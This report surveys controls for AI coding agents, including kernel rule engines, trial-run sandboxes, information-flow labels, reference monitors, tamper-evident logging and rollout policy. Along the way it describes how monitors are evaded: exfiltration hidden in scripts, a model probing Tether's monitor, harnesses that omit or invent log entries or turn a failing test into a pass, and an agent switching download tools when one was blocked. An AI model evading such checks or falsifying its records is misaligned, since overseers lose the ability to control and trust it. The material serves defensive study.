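ActPlane detected 77.2 percent of the violations, while the three tool-level methods detected 34 to 40 percent. All four methods performed about equally on direct violations. The tool-level methods detected fewer than ActPlane when a script broke the rule, and almost none when the violation began from a harmless-looking file. The invented session suggests the same result, because its hook receives only `npm test`.

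The size of the gap depends on the benchmark, which ActPlane designed to include indirect violations. Exactly a third of the violations were direct, and the tool-level methods detected little more than a third of the total. If nine out of ten had been direct, the tool-level methods would probably have come close to ActPlane. No one has measured the proportion of direct violations in real sessions.

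The 75.8 percent figure depends on both how many violations the engine detected and how often the agent then complied. Without explanations, the engine detected nearly as many violations (75.4 percent), but the agent complied after only 31.4 percent of those detections, compared with 97.7 percent with explanations. As a result, ActPlane without explanations corrected fewer violations than a simple list of text patterns did. It still scored higher overall because it interfered with only one compliant trace.

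With explanations, the number of compliant traces it interfered with rose to 18, nearly a quarter of them. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of these to rules that were too broad, but the rules were just as broad without explanations. A likely reason for the increase is that many rules only notify, which has no effect if the agent receives no message. When the agent does receive a mistaken message, it may abandon work it was allowed to do. The compliant traces were also deliberately kept close to the forbidden actions, so a quarter is probably too high an estimate for ordinary work.

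For a security team that wants to stop an upload, the detection figures are more useful than the combined score, because refusing the connection protects the key even if the agent never identifies the reason. If the rule only sends a notification, though, the upload can still go through.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second language model. ActPlane scored 77.4 percent, and the methods ranked in the same order. They also let the agent that wrote the rules revise them once, after seeing the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to correct. With the revised rules, ActPlane corrected 26 of the 28, and its detection rate for all 114 violations rose from 77.2 to 94.7 percent. This shows that an agent can repair faulty rules after seeing where they failed, but the test doesn't show how well the revised rules would work on new cases.

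With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9 percent to the time taken to replay an agent's tool actions and 6.5 percent to the time taken to build the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the kernel build took up to 8.4 percent longer. No rule fired during these tests, so they leave out the time spent refusing an action, explaining the refusal and waiting for the agent to try something else.

A separate test gave an agent 361 workplace tasks designed to lead it into harmful actions. Without restraints, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. With rules generated from the task descriptions, ActPlane stopped 78 of those cases, or 74 percent. It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the harms it missed were in chat messages or file contents, and others happened inside a separate service, such as a database, where ActPlane had no hook.

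### Trying a command before it counts

ActPlane checks operations while a command runs on the real system. If the tenth operation breaks a rule, the first nine have already taken effect. Tether, which Sistla and colleagues developed largely at Google, first runs each command in a disposable copy of its surroundings:

1. Tether places a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
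2. A tracing program, strace, records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds its network requests.
3. Tether translates the system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
4. The policy engine checks these actions against the rules. Tether then commits the changes to the real file system or discards the layer.

The proxy can't hold every request until the command ends, because many programs wait for a reply before they continue. It forwards a request if all the actions so far comply with the policy. If the command later breaks a rule, Tether can discard the file changes but can't recall forwarded requests.

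When a process reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, the system calls alone don't show whether the written data came from `a.txt`. As a precaution, Tether treats the write as a copy and gives `b.txt` the label of `a.txt`.

Tether also keeps a label *T* for the agent's own context, meaning everything the agent has read so far. Let *x* ⊔ *y* stand for a label at least as strict as both *x* and *y*, and no stricter than it needs to be. When the agent reads file *f*, Tether updates *T*:

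*T* ← *T* ⊔ *σ*(*f*)

A command that copies a file without printing it changes the new file's label but not *T*, because the contents never reached the model. Tether's full policy has four confidentiality levels: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. The agent can upload *f* to an ordinary outside server only if *T* ⊔ *σ*(*f*) is no stricter than Internal. The rule includes the agent's own label, *T*, because an agent that has read a secret could reword it in a new file.

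The default labels mark cloud credentials as Secret, so in the invented session Tether would treat the script's connection as an upload of a secret file and drop the request. Any files the tests had written would disappear with the layer. A genuine cloud login would fail too, unless the company had made an exception for it.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They proved seven properties of it, including that data labelled Secret can never go to a host outside the local network. The proofs hold for any sequence of the 11 actions, but they assume that Tether has translated the system calls correctly. To look for translation errors, the team generated random chains of file operations and had another model try to defeat the monitor in ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions of Tether, as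 the team fixed the faults it exposed.

### What Tether's 100 percent covers

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks that pair coding tasks with harmful side tasks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews each proposed action, on the same sessions. They ran auto mode with its default rules, then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

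| Monitor | Attacks stopped, first benchmark | False positives, first benchmark | Attacks stopped, second benchmark | False positives, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether stopped all 344 attacks. On the second benchmark, auto mode with the same policy missed two attacks but raised about a third as many false alarms as Tether. Auto mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects the command line doesn't reveal. This agrees with the ActPlane comparison, which a different team ran on different tasks.

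All 344 attacks were "in scope", meaning that every action ran in the foreground and Tether could trace and translate it. Sistla and colleagues first removed sessions they couldn't replay from start to finish, including those that needed outside services they couldn't imitate. They then set aside sessions with background processes, database operations or other actions that Tether doesn't yet model.

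Of the replayable sessions that were set aside, 28.2 percent in the first benchmark and 22.1 percent in the second needed a judgement about content. An agent that puts a harmful change into a file it may edit breaks no rule about data flow, so no monitor of this kind can catch it. Another 36.3 percent in the first benchmark and 71.5 percent in the second used background processes or databases. Tether can stop those sessions or refer them to a person if the policy bans such operations altogether. However, many ordinary tests need a database, and the false-positive rates in the table don't include the effect of that ban.

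The paper gives these exclusions as percentages without session counts, so the 100 percent can't be converted into a share of all the attacks in the two benchmarks. The exclusions also favour Tether over auto mode, because they remove the attacks that could be recognised only by reading content.

The policy may fit the benchmarks unusually well. A language model drafted it, and the team repeatedly ran it on benchmark sessions and revised it until it met the safety properties without blocking too much harmless work. The team set labels and exceptions for each task from the description of the legitimate job and didn't use the harmful side tasks for that step. Even so, a company that wrote a policy for its own projects would probably see more false alarms at first.

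Of the 74 false positives, 50 involved edits to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, and 7 involved servers that the task hadn't declared. A company might well want to know about those. The other 17 came from reading files, often through broad searches such as `grep -r`, which opens every file below a folder. If one of the files is secret, Tether treats it as read by the agent and blocks later actions. Across a whole company, false positives in even 5 percent of harmless sessions could far outnumber the alarms from real attacks.

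The delay added by trial runs is unknown. Sistla and colleagues say strace slowed their experiments and suggest replacing it with a faster tracer, possibly based on eBPF, but they give no measurements. Until someone times the prototype with real agents, a company can't tell whether developers would tolerate a trial run of every command. The prototype also decrypts web traffic only for the imitation servers in its tests.

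### A smaller set of rules

Writing a policy with dozens of rules is a lot of work. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from the team that also built Agent-Warden, offers only three choices for each file or folder on a list. `allow` adds no restriction, `deny` blocks access, and `no_egress` lets a process read the file but then cuts off that process's network access. A language model can suggest a choice for each item, but a person must confirm every one, and the kernel must load the confirmed list before the task starts.

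The `no_egress` restriction spreads from a process to its children, to files it writes and to other local programs that receive its data. ContractWarden checks for this restriction when a process creates a network socket, connects or sends data. The last check covers connections that were already open when the process read the file.

If the company chose `no_egress` for the credentials file, `scripts/setup.js` could read the key but not then contact 203.0.113.25. It could not log in to the cloud provider either, because ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations. The restriction might also spread further than the company intended, because the script prints its results through a pipe, a channel between two programs, and ContractWarden passes the restriction along pipes. If the harness reads that output, it should lose network access too, including its connection to a model on the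 supplier's servers. Cui and colleagues have not yet tested realistic agent sessions, where this problem would appear.

Each of 19 security tests was run 30 times, and all 570 runs passed. The tests check, for example, whether a restriction still applies after data is copied through another file. The repetitions show that the results are stable, but they cover only the same 19 situations.

The team also ran each test once on a fixed version of ActPlane. It passed 9, partly passed 4, failed 3, did not support 2, and handled 1 in a way that made comparison difficult. One gap was the lack of a check at the moment of sending. In another case, ActPlane blocked the creation of a file but left an empty one behind. Cui and colleagues caution that they derived the tests from ContractWarden's aims and that the tests omit much of what ActPlane is for, such as rules about the order of events. ContractWarden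 could not express one such rule, "run the tests before committing".

On workloads that did little except open, read and close files, the two systems slowed the computer by very different amounts:

| Machine | ContractWarden | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 12.0–12.9% | 33.4–61.0% |
| Physical computer | 35.8–61.5% | 136.9–179.0% |

These figures are consistent with the 1.9 to 8.4 percent that Zheng and colleagues measured, because agents and compilers spend a much smaller share of their time on file operations. In another ContractWarden test, opening, reading and closing a public file a million times took about a quarter of a second longer with the system on. Most agent sessions would hardly slow down, but a tool that scans a very large project might slow down noticeably.

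### When too much gets a label

The harness that loses its network access is an example of over-labelling, which researchers also call label creep. A label spreads to something that contains no sensitive data, and the rules then block harmless work. Some over-labelling is unavoidable, because a control that passes on labels only when the flow of sensitive data is certain will miss real leaks.

Language models make the problem worse. In an ordinary program, an analyst can sometimes show that one value doesn't depend on another. But a model takes in its whole context at once, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a given sentence of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem. For now, a cautious system has to give the model's output the labels of all its inputs.

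The longer a session lasts, the more likely the agent is to have read something sensitive. If each tool call has an independent chance *p* of bringing in a sensitive label, the chance that the agent's context has no such label after *n* calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 percent, that is about 13 percent after 100 calls and 0.2 percent after 300. Once a label enters the context, everything the agent writes may carry it, and so may any program that reads those files. In Tether, one careless search early in the day could block every upload until the session ends.

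In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread among several cooperating agents. They generated thousands of random tasks, marked some tool calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. The simulation used no language model, and its agents kept every label they received.

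The arrangement of the agents affected how far sensitive labels spread. In tasks with 20 calls, 4 of them sensitive, five agents that communicated through a central coordinator had about 5 percentage points more calls under a sensitive label than agents that communicated directly, because the coordinator picked up labels from everything it passed on. This gap grew with the number of tool calls. Using more agents reduced the spread, since each had its own context, but it also created more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all talk to one another have 10 connections, and 20 agents have 190. Giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents also reduced the spread.

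A company could apply this by having one subagent handle the cloud login and report only whether it worked. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a stricter version used by FIDES and a similar system called CaMeL. One model plans the work without seeing untrusted data, and a second, isolated model processes that data. The planner passes the results to tools as named variables without reading them, so its context doesn't pick up their labels. This works at the level of tool calls and doesn't stop labels from spreading among the files and processes that a shell command touches.

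Even the best arrangement in the simulation left some harmless calls under a sensitive label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove a label. A trusted program might check that a status report contains no inventory entries and then mark it as Public, or a person might approve the report's release. The agent must not make this decision itself, because a prompt injection could persuade it to declare a stolen key harmless.

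In ActPlane, whoever wrote a rule can clear its labels, but an agent can't clear the labels of a rule it inherited. Neither Tether nor ContractWarden yet has a way to remove a label during a task. In ContractWarden, ending a task clears the labels on its processes, but files the task wrote may keep their labels and pass them to the next program that opens the files.

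## What makes a control or a record independent of the agent?

Rules against uploading credentials offer little protection, and logs offer little proof, if the agent can change them. Suppliers often describe their security products as independent of the agent, which can mean independent of the agent's process, of the user account it runs under, or of the company that supplies the agent.

### Process, account and supplier

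A control is independent of the agent's process if it works whether or not the harness calls it. Such a control protects against an agent's mistakes. It can still refuse a deletion if the model picks the wrong folder or a fault in the harness skips a check.

Independence from the user account protects against a manipulated agent. After a prompt injection, the agent's commands still run as the developer, so they can change any settings file or local log that the developer can change, and stop any program that the developer can stop. They cannot change or stop a control that runs under a more privileged account.

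Independence from the supplier protects against the supplier's omissions and faults. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an omission in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several calls in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor its refusal. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model lacked tool calls. Nobody had tampered with these records, and each one looked complete.

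| Where the control is | Independent of the agent's process? | Independent of the user account? | Independent of the agent's supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform settings | No, because the harness applies them | Partly: users can't change central requirements, but the harness runs under their account | No |
| Hooks | Partly: the hook is a separate program, but the harness has to call it | Partly, if an administrator installs and protects them | Partly: the company can write the rules, but the supplier's harness has to obey the verdict |
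| Kernel controls | Yes | Yes, if an administrator loads the rules and the developer has no administrator rights | Yes, unless the agent's supplier sets the rules, as in a built-in sandbox |
| A separate machine, such as a proxy or log server | Yes | Yes, if the developer's account can't administer it | Yes, if the company or another supplier runs it |

The condition about administrator rights matters because many developers have these rights on their own laptops. If an agent can use them without a password, it can switch off a kernel control as easily as a hook, and only the separate machine remains out of its reach.

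Platform transcripts do better than platform settings, because the supplier keeps them off the laptop, but they still depend on the supplier.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers have had a standard for such controls since Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Anderson's panel assumed that one of the legitimate users was malicious and could run any program. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

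- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but a program read or wrote files by calling the operating system, which ran with that check suspended. The check was therefore not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because the operating system's 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

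Hooks fail the first condition in much the same way. Claude Code's hook doesn't run when a user mentions a file with @, and a hook that fails open lets the call through when the hook itself fails. The kernel comes closer to meeting the condition because every program on the laptop has to go through it to open a file, but it can't check what happens inside a remote service. A proxy meets the condition only if traffic has no other way out. Dai and colleagues confined each test run to a network whose only exit was their logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in 84 runs.

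A hook that the developer installed is not protected from tampering, because the developer's account can edit it. An administrator can protect the hook's settings, but the developer's account may still be able to replace the harness that reads them. Kernel rules are protected if a privileged process loads them before the agent starts, as with ActPlane's inherited rules. A proxy is protected if the agent cannot administer the machine.

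No common enforcement point on a laptop fully meets the third condition. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code. Zheng and colleagues treat ActPlane's kernel engine as trusted, and their guarantees don't cover attacks on the kernel itself. A small proxy comes closer, although it too runs on an operating system. A language model that judges commands, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, doesn't meet the condition at all, because nobody can check every input it might receive.

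Testing a large control doesn't make up for its size. Anderson's panel argued that a system's security is still unknown after a team of attackers fails to break into it. By the same reasoning, Tether's perfect score against recorded attacks doesn't establish that it is secure.

Anderson also wrote that nobody could guarantee an operating system had no hidden way in as long as its manufacturer maintained it. He planned to put the security functions into a few modules, which vetted staff would write in a secure environment. Few companies could do that for their developers' laptops, so in practice being independent of the agent's supplier means depending on a different supplier.

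### Assuming that the agent will turn malicious

ClawLess, a research framework from April 2026, makes the same assumption about the agent that Anderson's panel made about the user. It starts from the premises that agents can carry out sophisticated attacks and that someone will eventually lure them into doing so. A control therefore can't rely on the agent's cooperation, which rules out training or instructions as the main defence.

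This affects the design in several ways. ClawLess describes files, folders, network sockets, devices and processes as entities, and gives the agent permissions on each. One permission, Visible, lets the agent refer to a credential without reading it. The rule for all credentials is:

Credential(*f*) ⇒ *P*(*f*, Agent) = Visible

If file *f* is a credential, the agent's only permission on it is Visible. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tests whether a configuration satisfies rules like this one and warns the developer if it doesn't.

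ClawLess then turns the rules into checks on system calls. It runs the agent on a user-space kernel, a program that handles system calls between the agent and the real kernel. It intercepts the calls with eBPF. External scripts run in an inner sandbox with only some of the agent's permissions.

In the invented session, `scripts/setup.js` would run in the inner sandbox. The agent can't read the credentials file, so the script couldn't either. A genuine cloud login would fail too, unless a trusted program outside the sandbox used the key on the agent's behalf.

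ActPlane corrected many violations only because the agent complied with its explanations. A malicious agent has no reason to comply, so only ActPlane's refusals would count as successes against it.

ClawLess gives no figures for attacks stopped, harmless work blocked or time added. Its solver formally checks a configuration against the rules, but someone still has to map each permission to the right system calls. A single call can need two permissions. For example, `sendfile` copies data directly between files, so it needs permission to read one and write the other. If the mapping omits a call, the protection fails even though the proof about the rules is still valid.

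### Records that the agent cannot quietly change

A record is independent of the developer's account when a separate, privileged process writes it to a place that account can't change. This protection holds until someone gains administrator rights. Most system loggers queue events before saving them, and an intruder who gains those rights quickly enough may be able to alter the queue.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logger that closes this gap by running in the Linux kernel through eBPF. As each event occurs, Nitro uses a secret key to update a short authentication code, then immediately replaces the key. An intruder who takes over a moment later can't recover the old key, so can't produce a valid code for an altered entry. Under heavy load, Nitro lost almost no events, while the other loggers in the comparison lost 31 to 98 percent.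 An overloaded logger might therefore drop an important event even without an attack.

The second measure is to send each record to another machine immediately. After the copy arrives, nothing that happens on the laptop can change it. Only records still waiting on the laptop remain exposed, which is a good reason not to send them in nightly batches.

The third measure shows whether someone has changed the records. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on dating digital documents. It uses a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

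*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the *i*-th record and *hᵢ* is its hash. A real hash function produces a long string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same string. For an example simple enough to check by hand, let *H*(*h*, *e*) be the last three digits of 7*h* + *e*, start with *h₀* = 0, and represent each record by an invented number.

| Record | *eᵢ* | Calculation | *hᵢ* |
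|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process 4127 starts | 127 | 7 × 0 + 127 = 127 | 127 |
| 2. It reads the credentials file | 512 | 7 × 127 + 512 = 1,401 | 401 |
| 3. It sends 2,310 bytes | 310 | 7 × 401 + 310 = 3,117 | 117 |

Suppose someone edits record 2 to show the process reading a harmless file, which changes the record's number to 500. A checker recalculates the second hash as 389, but the log contains 401, so the change is obvious. Removing record 2 also breaks the chain, because the hash of record 3 would then be 199 instead of 117.

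Deleting record 3 causes no such mismatch, because the hashes of the two remaining records, 127 and 401, are still correct. Deleting records 2 and 3 also leaves a valid chain. The upload has disappeared, and nothing in the log shows that a third record ever existed.

A person who can replace the whole log can also edit record 2 and recalculate the hashes from there on. The new hashes, 127, 389 and 033, form a valid chain. This also works with a real hash function, because anyone can compute the hashes.

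Keeping the latest hash and the number of records somewhere else solves both problems. If another machine holds "three records, 117", neither the shortened log nor the rewritten one will match. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, makes its latest hash available so that operators can copy it to storage that doesn't allow changes. Records added after the last saved hash can still be changed or deleted without detection. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) limits these to the records from one pass through the agent's loop by saving a checkpoint on each pass.

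It also matters who holds the saved hash. If the same administrators control the log and the hash, they can change both. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's own control doesn't remove the need to trust the operator. A company investigating its own laptops may be willing to trust its administrators, but a customer or a court may not be.

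Deleting a record breaks a hash chain, which can conflict with the duty to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by hashing a fingerprint of the sensitive content instead of the content itself. It can then erase the encrypted prompt or output after the retention period without breaking the chain.

### Signing with a key in the hardware

A digital signature can show which device produced a record. The device signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Software that steals the private key can sign false records on another machine, so many computers keep such keys in a security chip (a TPM on PCs, the Secure Enclave on Macs) that signs on request but doesn't release the key.

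Ceros, from the security company Beyond Identity, is a commercial example. According to a March 2026 walkthrough in The Hacker News, it signs every log entry with a hardware-bound key before the entry leaves the laptop. Each entry includes the user, the agent's actions, the chain of programs that launched the agent, and the laptop's security state, such as whether disk encryption is on. Ceros can also check a tool call against the company's policies before it runs.

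A signature makes later changes to the log detectable, which is weaker than the article's claim that nobody can make them. It can't prevent someone from deleting an entry, and a chip will sign a false entry if the software that uses it submits one. The article also claims that the log meets several compliance standards' requirements for tamper-evident records, but it cites no auditor's finding.

Beyond Identity's *Your First 5 Minutes with Ceros* shows how independent Ceros is of the agent in a basic installation. A developer installs it with npm and starts the agent with `ceros claude`. In the sample log, the developer's shell starts Node, Node starts Ceros, and Ceros starts the agent. Ceros therefore runs outside Claude Code's process. It also comes from a different supplier, but it appears to run under the developer's account. The signing key in the chip is better protected than the program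 that controls what gets signed. A company could install Ceros differently, and would need to find out which parts run with higher privileges.

### What an intact record can leave out

None of these methods shows that a record is complete or true. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to a harness and then making the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

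The paper also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. Thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check, and three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical company that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The records can't show whether the agent sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log dropped it, or a person used the same account.

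A better signature on the agent's log wouldn't reveal an email the log omits. If the agent sends three approved emails and a fourth without approval, but leaves the fourth out of its log, the log is identical to the one it would have written after sending only the three. Any check that reads only the log must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Telling the cases apart requires a record from a second writer, such as the gateway, that would differ between them.

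Dai and colleagues built such a writer. It logged the messages between the harness and the model, as well as the programs started and files changed. They compared this ledger with the harness's record. An entry found only in the ledger suggests an omission, and one found only in the harness's record suggests an invention. In 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations. It reported nothing invented in the 84 unaltered records, but found 15 with tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

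The test covered three harnesses and tasks of up to seven minutes. On an earlier set of runs, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the team extended its list of exceptions, so a company with an unfamiliar harness can expect some false alarms at first.

The second writer also has to record the right data. In another experiment, a modified harness changed the output of a failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic contained the false result too. Only the test process's exit code, which the ledger recorded at the operating-system level, exposed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

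In the invented session, a signed transcript would prove only that the agent reported passing tests in its closing message. The exit code from the operating system would support that claim, but it shows only that the test program reported success, and a test that checks nothing also exits with zero.

The model supplier's records can also provide an outside check. The supplier had its own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and they matched the ledger exactly. This check works well when different companies supply the harness and the model. Anthropic supplies both for Claude Code, and OpenAI supplies both for Codex, so the supplier's copies would be less useful to a customer worried about the supplier's own omissions.

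### The case against full independence

A second supplier adds independence but usually needs access to the same sensitive material as the first. Beyond Identity's *Introducing the Agentic AI Trust Layer, Now Open for Public Preview* says that every prompt, response and tool call passes through the product, and its dashboard shows the full output of each command. If the test script in the invented session printed a cloud key, both suppliers could end up with the key. Beyond Identity also offers versions that run on the customer's own servers. These keep the data in the company, but the company then has another sensitive system to protect.

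Protecting a control or a record from changes made through the user's account normally requires privileged software, and a fault in that software can crash every laptop that runs it, as happened with the CrowdStrike update. The second supplier can also leave out the same kind of information as the first. A company that replaces the harness's log with another product's log still relies on a single source.

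The most independent control tends to have the least context. A kernel-level control made by another company might block a login that the developer asked for, or allow a harmful upload because the address is on an approved list. The agent's maker also knows when its harness adds a new tool or changes a log format, while an outside supplier may find out only when its product stops recognising the events.

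Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to check a particular claim. For the invented session, these could be the process and its parent, the path of any listed credentials file it opened, the network address, the number of bytes sent and the exit code. The company could collect these fields through the operating system and store them, along with the latest hash of the agent's own log, on a machine that its developers don't administer. The prompts and replies could stay with the agent's supplier, which already has them.

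## How should a security team introduce such rules?

A company that switched on every available control in one morning would probably block a lot of ordinary work by lunchtime, and its developers would want the controls off again. A staged introduction takes longer but lets the security team find its mistakes cheaply:

1. Find which agents run, and under whose accounts, because a rule can't cover an agent nobody knows about.
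2. Record sessions without blocking anything, to learn what the agents normally do.
3. Run the proposed rules in observe-only mode and study the refusals that would have occurred. A bad rule costs nobody any work at this stage.
4. Enforce a few prohibitions that have almost no legitimate exceptions.
5. Widen enforcement one rule and one team at a time, so that the cause of any new complaint is obvious.

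The case for this order rests mostly on reasoning, because the available studies measure single controls, not whole rollouts. OpenAI's account of its own deployment comes closest to covering a whole rollout. OpenAI keeps a common baseline, tries different Codex configurations on different teams, and uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, but it doesn't publish the results.

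### Finding the agents

Companies tend to overestimate how much they know about their AI agents. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* covers a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security staff. Most respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about, although 68 percent were confident they could monitor agents. Token Security, a vendor, commissioned the survey.

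A security team can start looking for agents in the process lists of its EDR product and the user lists of the company's AI platforms, but it will miss some. ITPro's *Shadow AI and the new visibility gap in software development* points out that developers who use personal laptops or personal API keys may be entirely outside the company's monitoring. The team has to ask those developers which agents they use, and they will answer more honestly if the company offers an approved agent instead of a ban.

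The inventory should list each agent's machine, supplier account and operating-system user, the credentials it can access, the person responsible for it, and a date for reviewing whether anyone still uses it. Only 21 percent of the organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

### Whose identity the agent uses

The inventory will probably show that most coding agents run under developers' own accounts. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules this out because nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the developer's. He would give every agent its own identity. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it uses only its own identity. An agent that changes infrastructure for an engineer also presents the engineer's identity,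 and may do only what both are allowed to do. The logs record both identities. This agent can propose a change, but it needs a separate permission and the usual review to apply it.

On a laptop, a separate identity could mean a separate operating-system account for the agent, so that it can't access the developer's private files by default. Some build tools rely on the developer's home folder, so the company would have to set them up again.

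Thakker also says never to give an agent a long-lived secret. He recommends combining short-lived credentials, which limit how long a stolen copy is useful, with a proxy that adds the credential to outgoing requests so that the agent never holds it. In the invented session, the billing test could log in through such a proxy, using a test-account key that expires after 15 minutes. `scripts/setup.js` would then have no credentials file to read.

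If the proxy adds credentials to any request the agent makes, a manipulated agent can still use them, even though it never sees them. The proxy therefore needs its own list of permitted destinations. Each agent also needs its own credential behind the proxy. Short-lived tokens give little protection if the means of renewing them is stored in the same folder.

Common practice falls short of this. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff by 1Password, which sells credential management. In that survey, 40 percent of the developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets.

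### A starting policy

Many teams have no rules to build on. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* reports that a quarter of the 831 engineers surveyed for the vendor Black Duck had no defined policy for AI coding.

The policy below adapts Thakker's ten lines to a project like the invented example. It places each rule where the check is hardest to bypass.

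| Subject | Action | Verdict | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Run the project's build, test and formatting tools, or Git commands that only read | Allow | Harness, with the command inside a sandbox |
| Commands | Add a new software package | Ask | Hook, backed by the internal package server |
| Commands | Deploy, migrate a database or delete shared data | Ask | Deployment system or cloud service |
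| Commands | Run anything else | Ask | Hook |
| Commands | Push to the main branch, or merge | Deny | Version-control service |
| Commands | Gain administrator rights | Deny | Operating system |
| Files | Read and write in the project folder | Allow | Sandbox |
| Files | Read one file elsewhere that the task needs | Ask | Harness, which then opens the sandbox for that file |
| Files | Read credentials, or change the agent's settings and hooks | Deny | Sandbox or other kernel rule |
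| Network | Contact the internal package server or a host the project needs | Allow | Proxy or firewall |
| Network | Contact an unfamiliar host | Ask | Proxy |
| Network | Contact a public text-sharing site | Deny | Proxy |
| MCP servers | Read through a server on the company's list | Allow | Platform settings |
| MCP servers | Write or send through a listed server | Ask | Hook |
| MCP servers | Use an unlisted server | Deny | Platform settings |

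If two rules match, the stricter one applies. The ban on credentials therefore holds even when someone has left a credentials file in the project folder.

The network rules resemble OpenAI's, which allow expected destinations, require approval for unfamiliar ones and block `pastebin.com`, a site for posting text. Thakker is stricter about files and would confine the agent to one copy of the project in a disposable environment. He would also log every command with the agent's identity and the task behind it, and end the session when it reaches a limit on spending or running time.

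Under this policy, the harness would still run `npm test` without a prompt. The kernel would block the script from opening the credentials file, and the proxy would hold the connection to 203.0.113.25.

### Why forbidden commands make a weak list

A list of dangerous commands, often a team's first idea, is hard to make complete because an ordinary laptop has many programs that can delete a file or send data. Thakker expects that "a coding agent will always find the command you didn't think to forbid". The agent needn't be malicious to do this. When Sophos' software blocked one download tool, Codex tried another.

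A limit on what an agent can reach restricts the outcome, whichever program makes the request. It also requires a much shorter list than a limit on commands, since a project may need a dozen network hosts but could use thousands of commands.

Lists of permitted commands are safer than lists of forbidden ones only if the entries are narrow. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules permit any Python or Node program, which can do almost anything. Even a narrow entry such as `npm test` needs the sandbox in the policy's first row, in line with NVIDIA's guidance.

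Limiting an agent to approved hosts also leaves a gap, because an approved host may accept data from anyone, and a request to it can carry a secret in the web address. Thakker doubts that network inspection can solve this. He would require a person's approval before an agent that has read untrusted content sends anything out.

### What approval prompts catch

An "ask" rule works only if the person reads the question. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts concern safe commands. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves even more, about 99 percent of the requests it receives. To measure whether users are paying attention, a security team has to plant a dangerous request and count the refusals.

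Anthropic showed a clearly dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. The command appeared in one prompt per session, and only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Psychologists call this decline habituation, meaning that people respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences.

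Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. A person answering prompts as these testers did would therefore catch very few of the commands the classifier misses. Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful.

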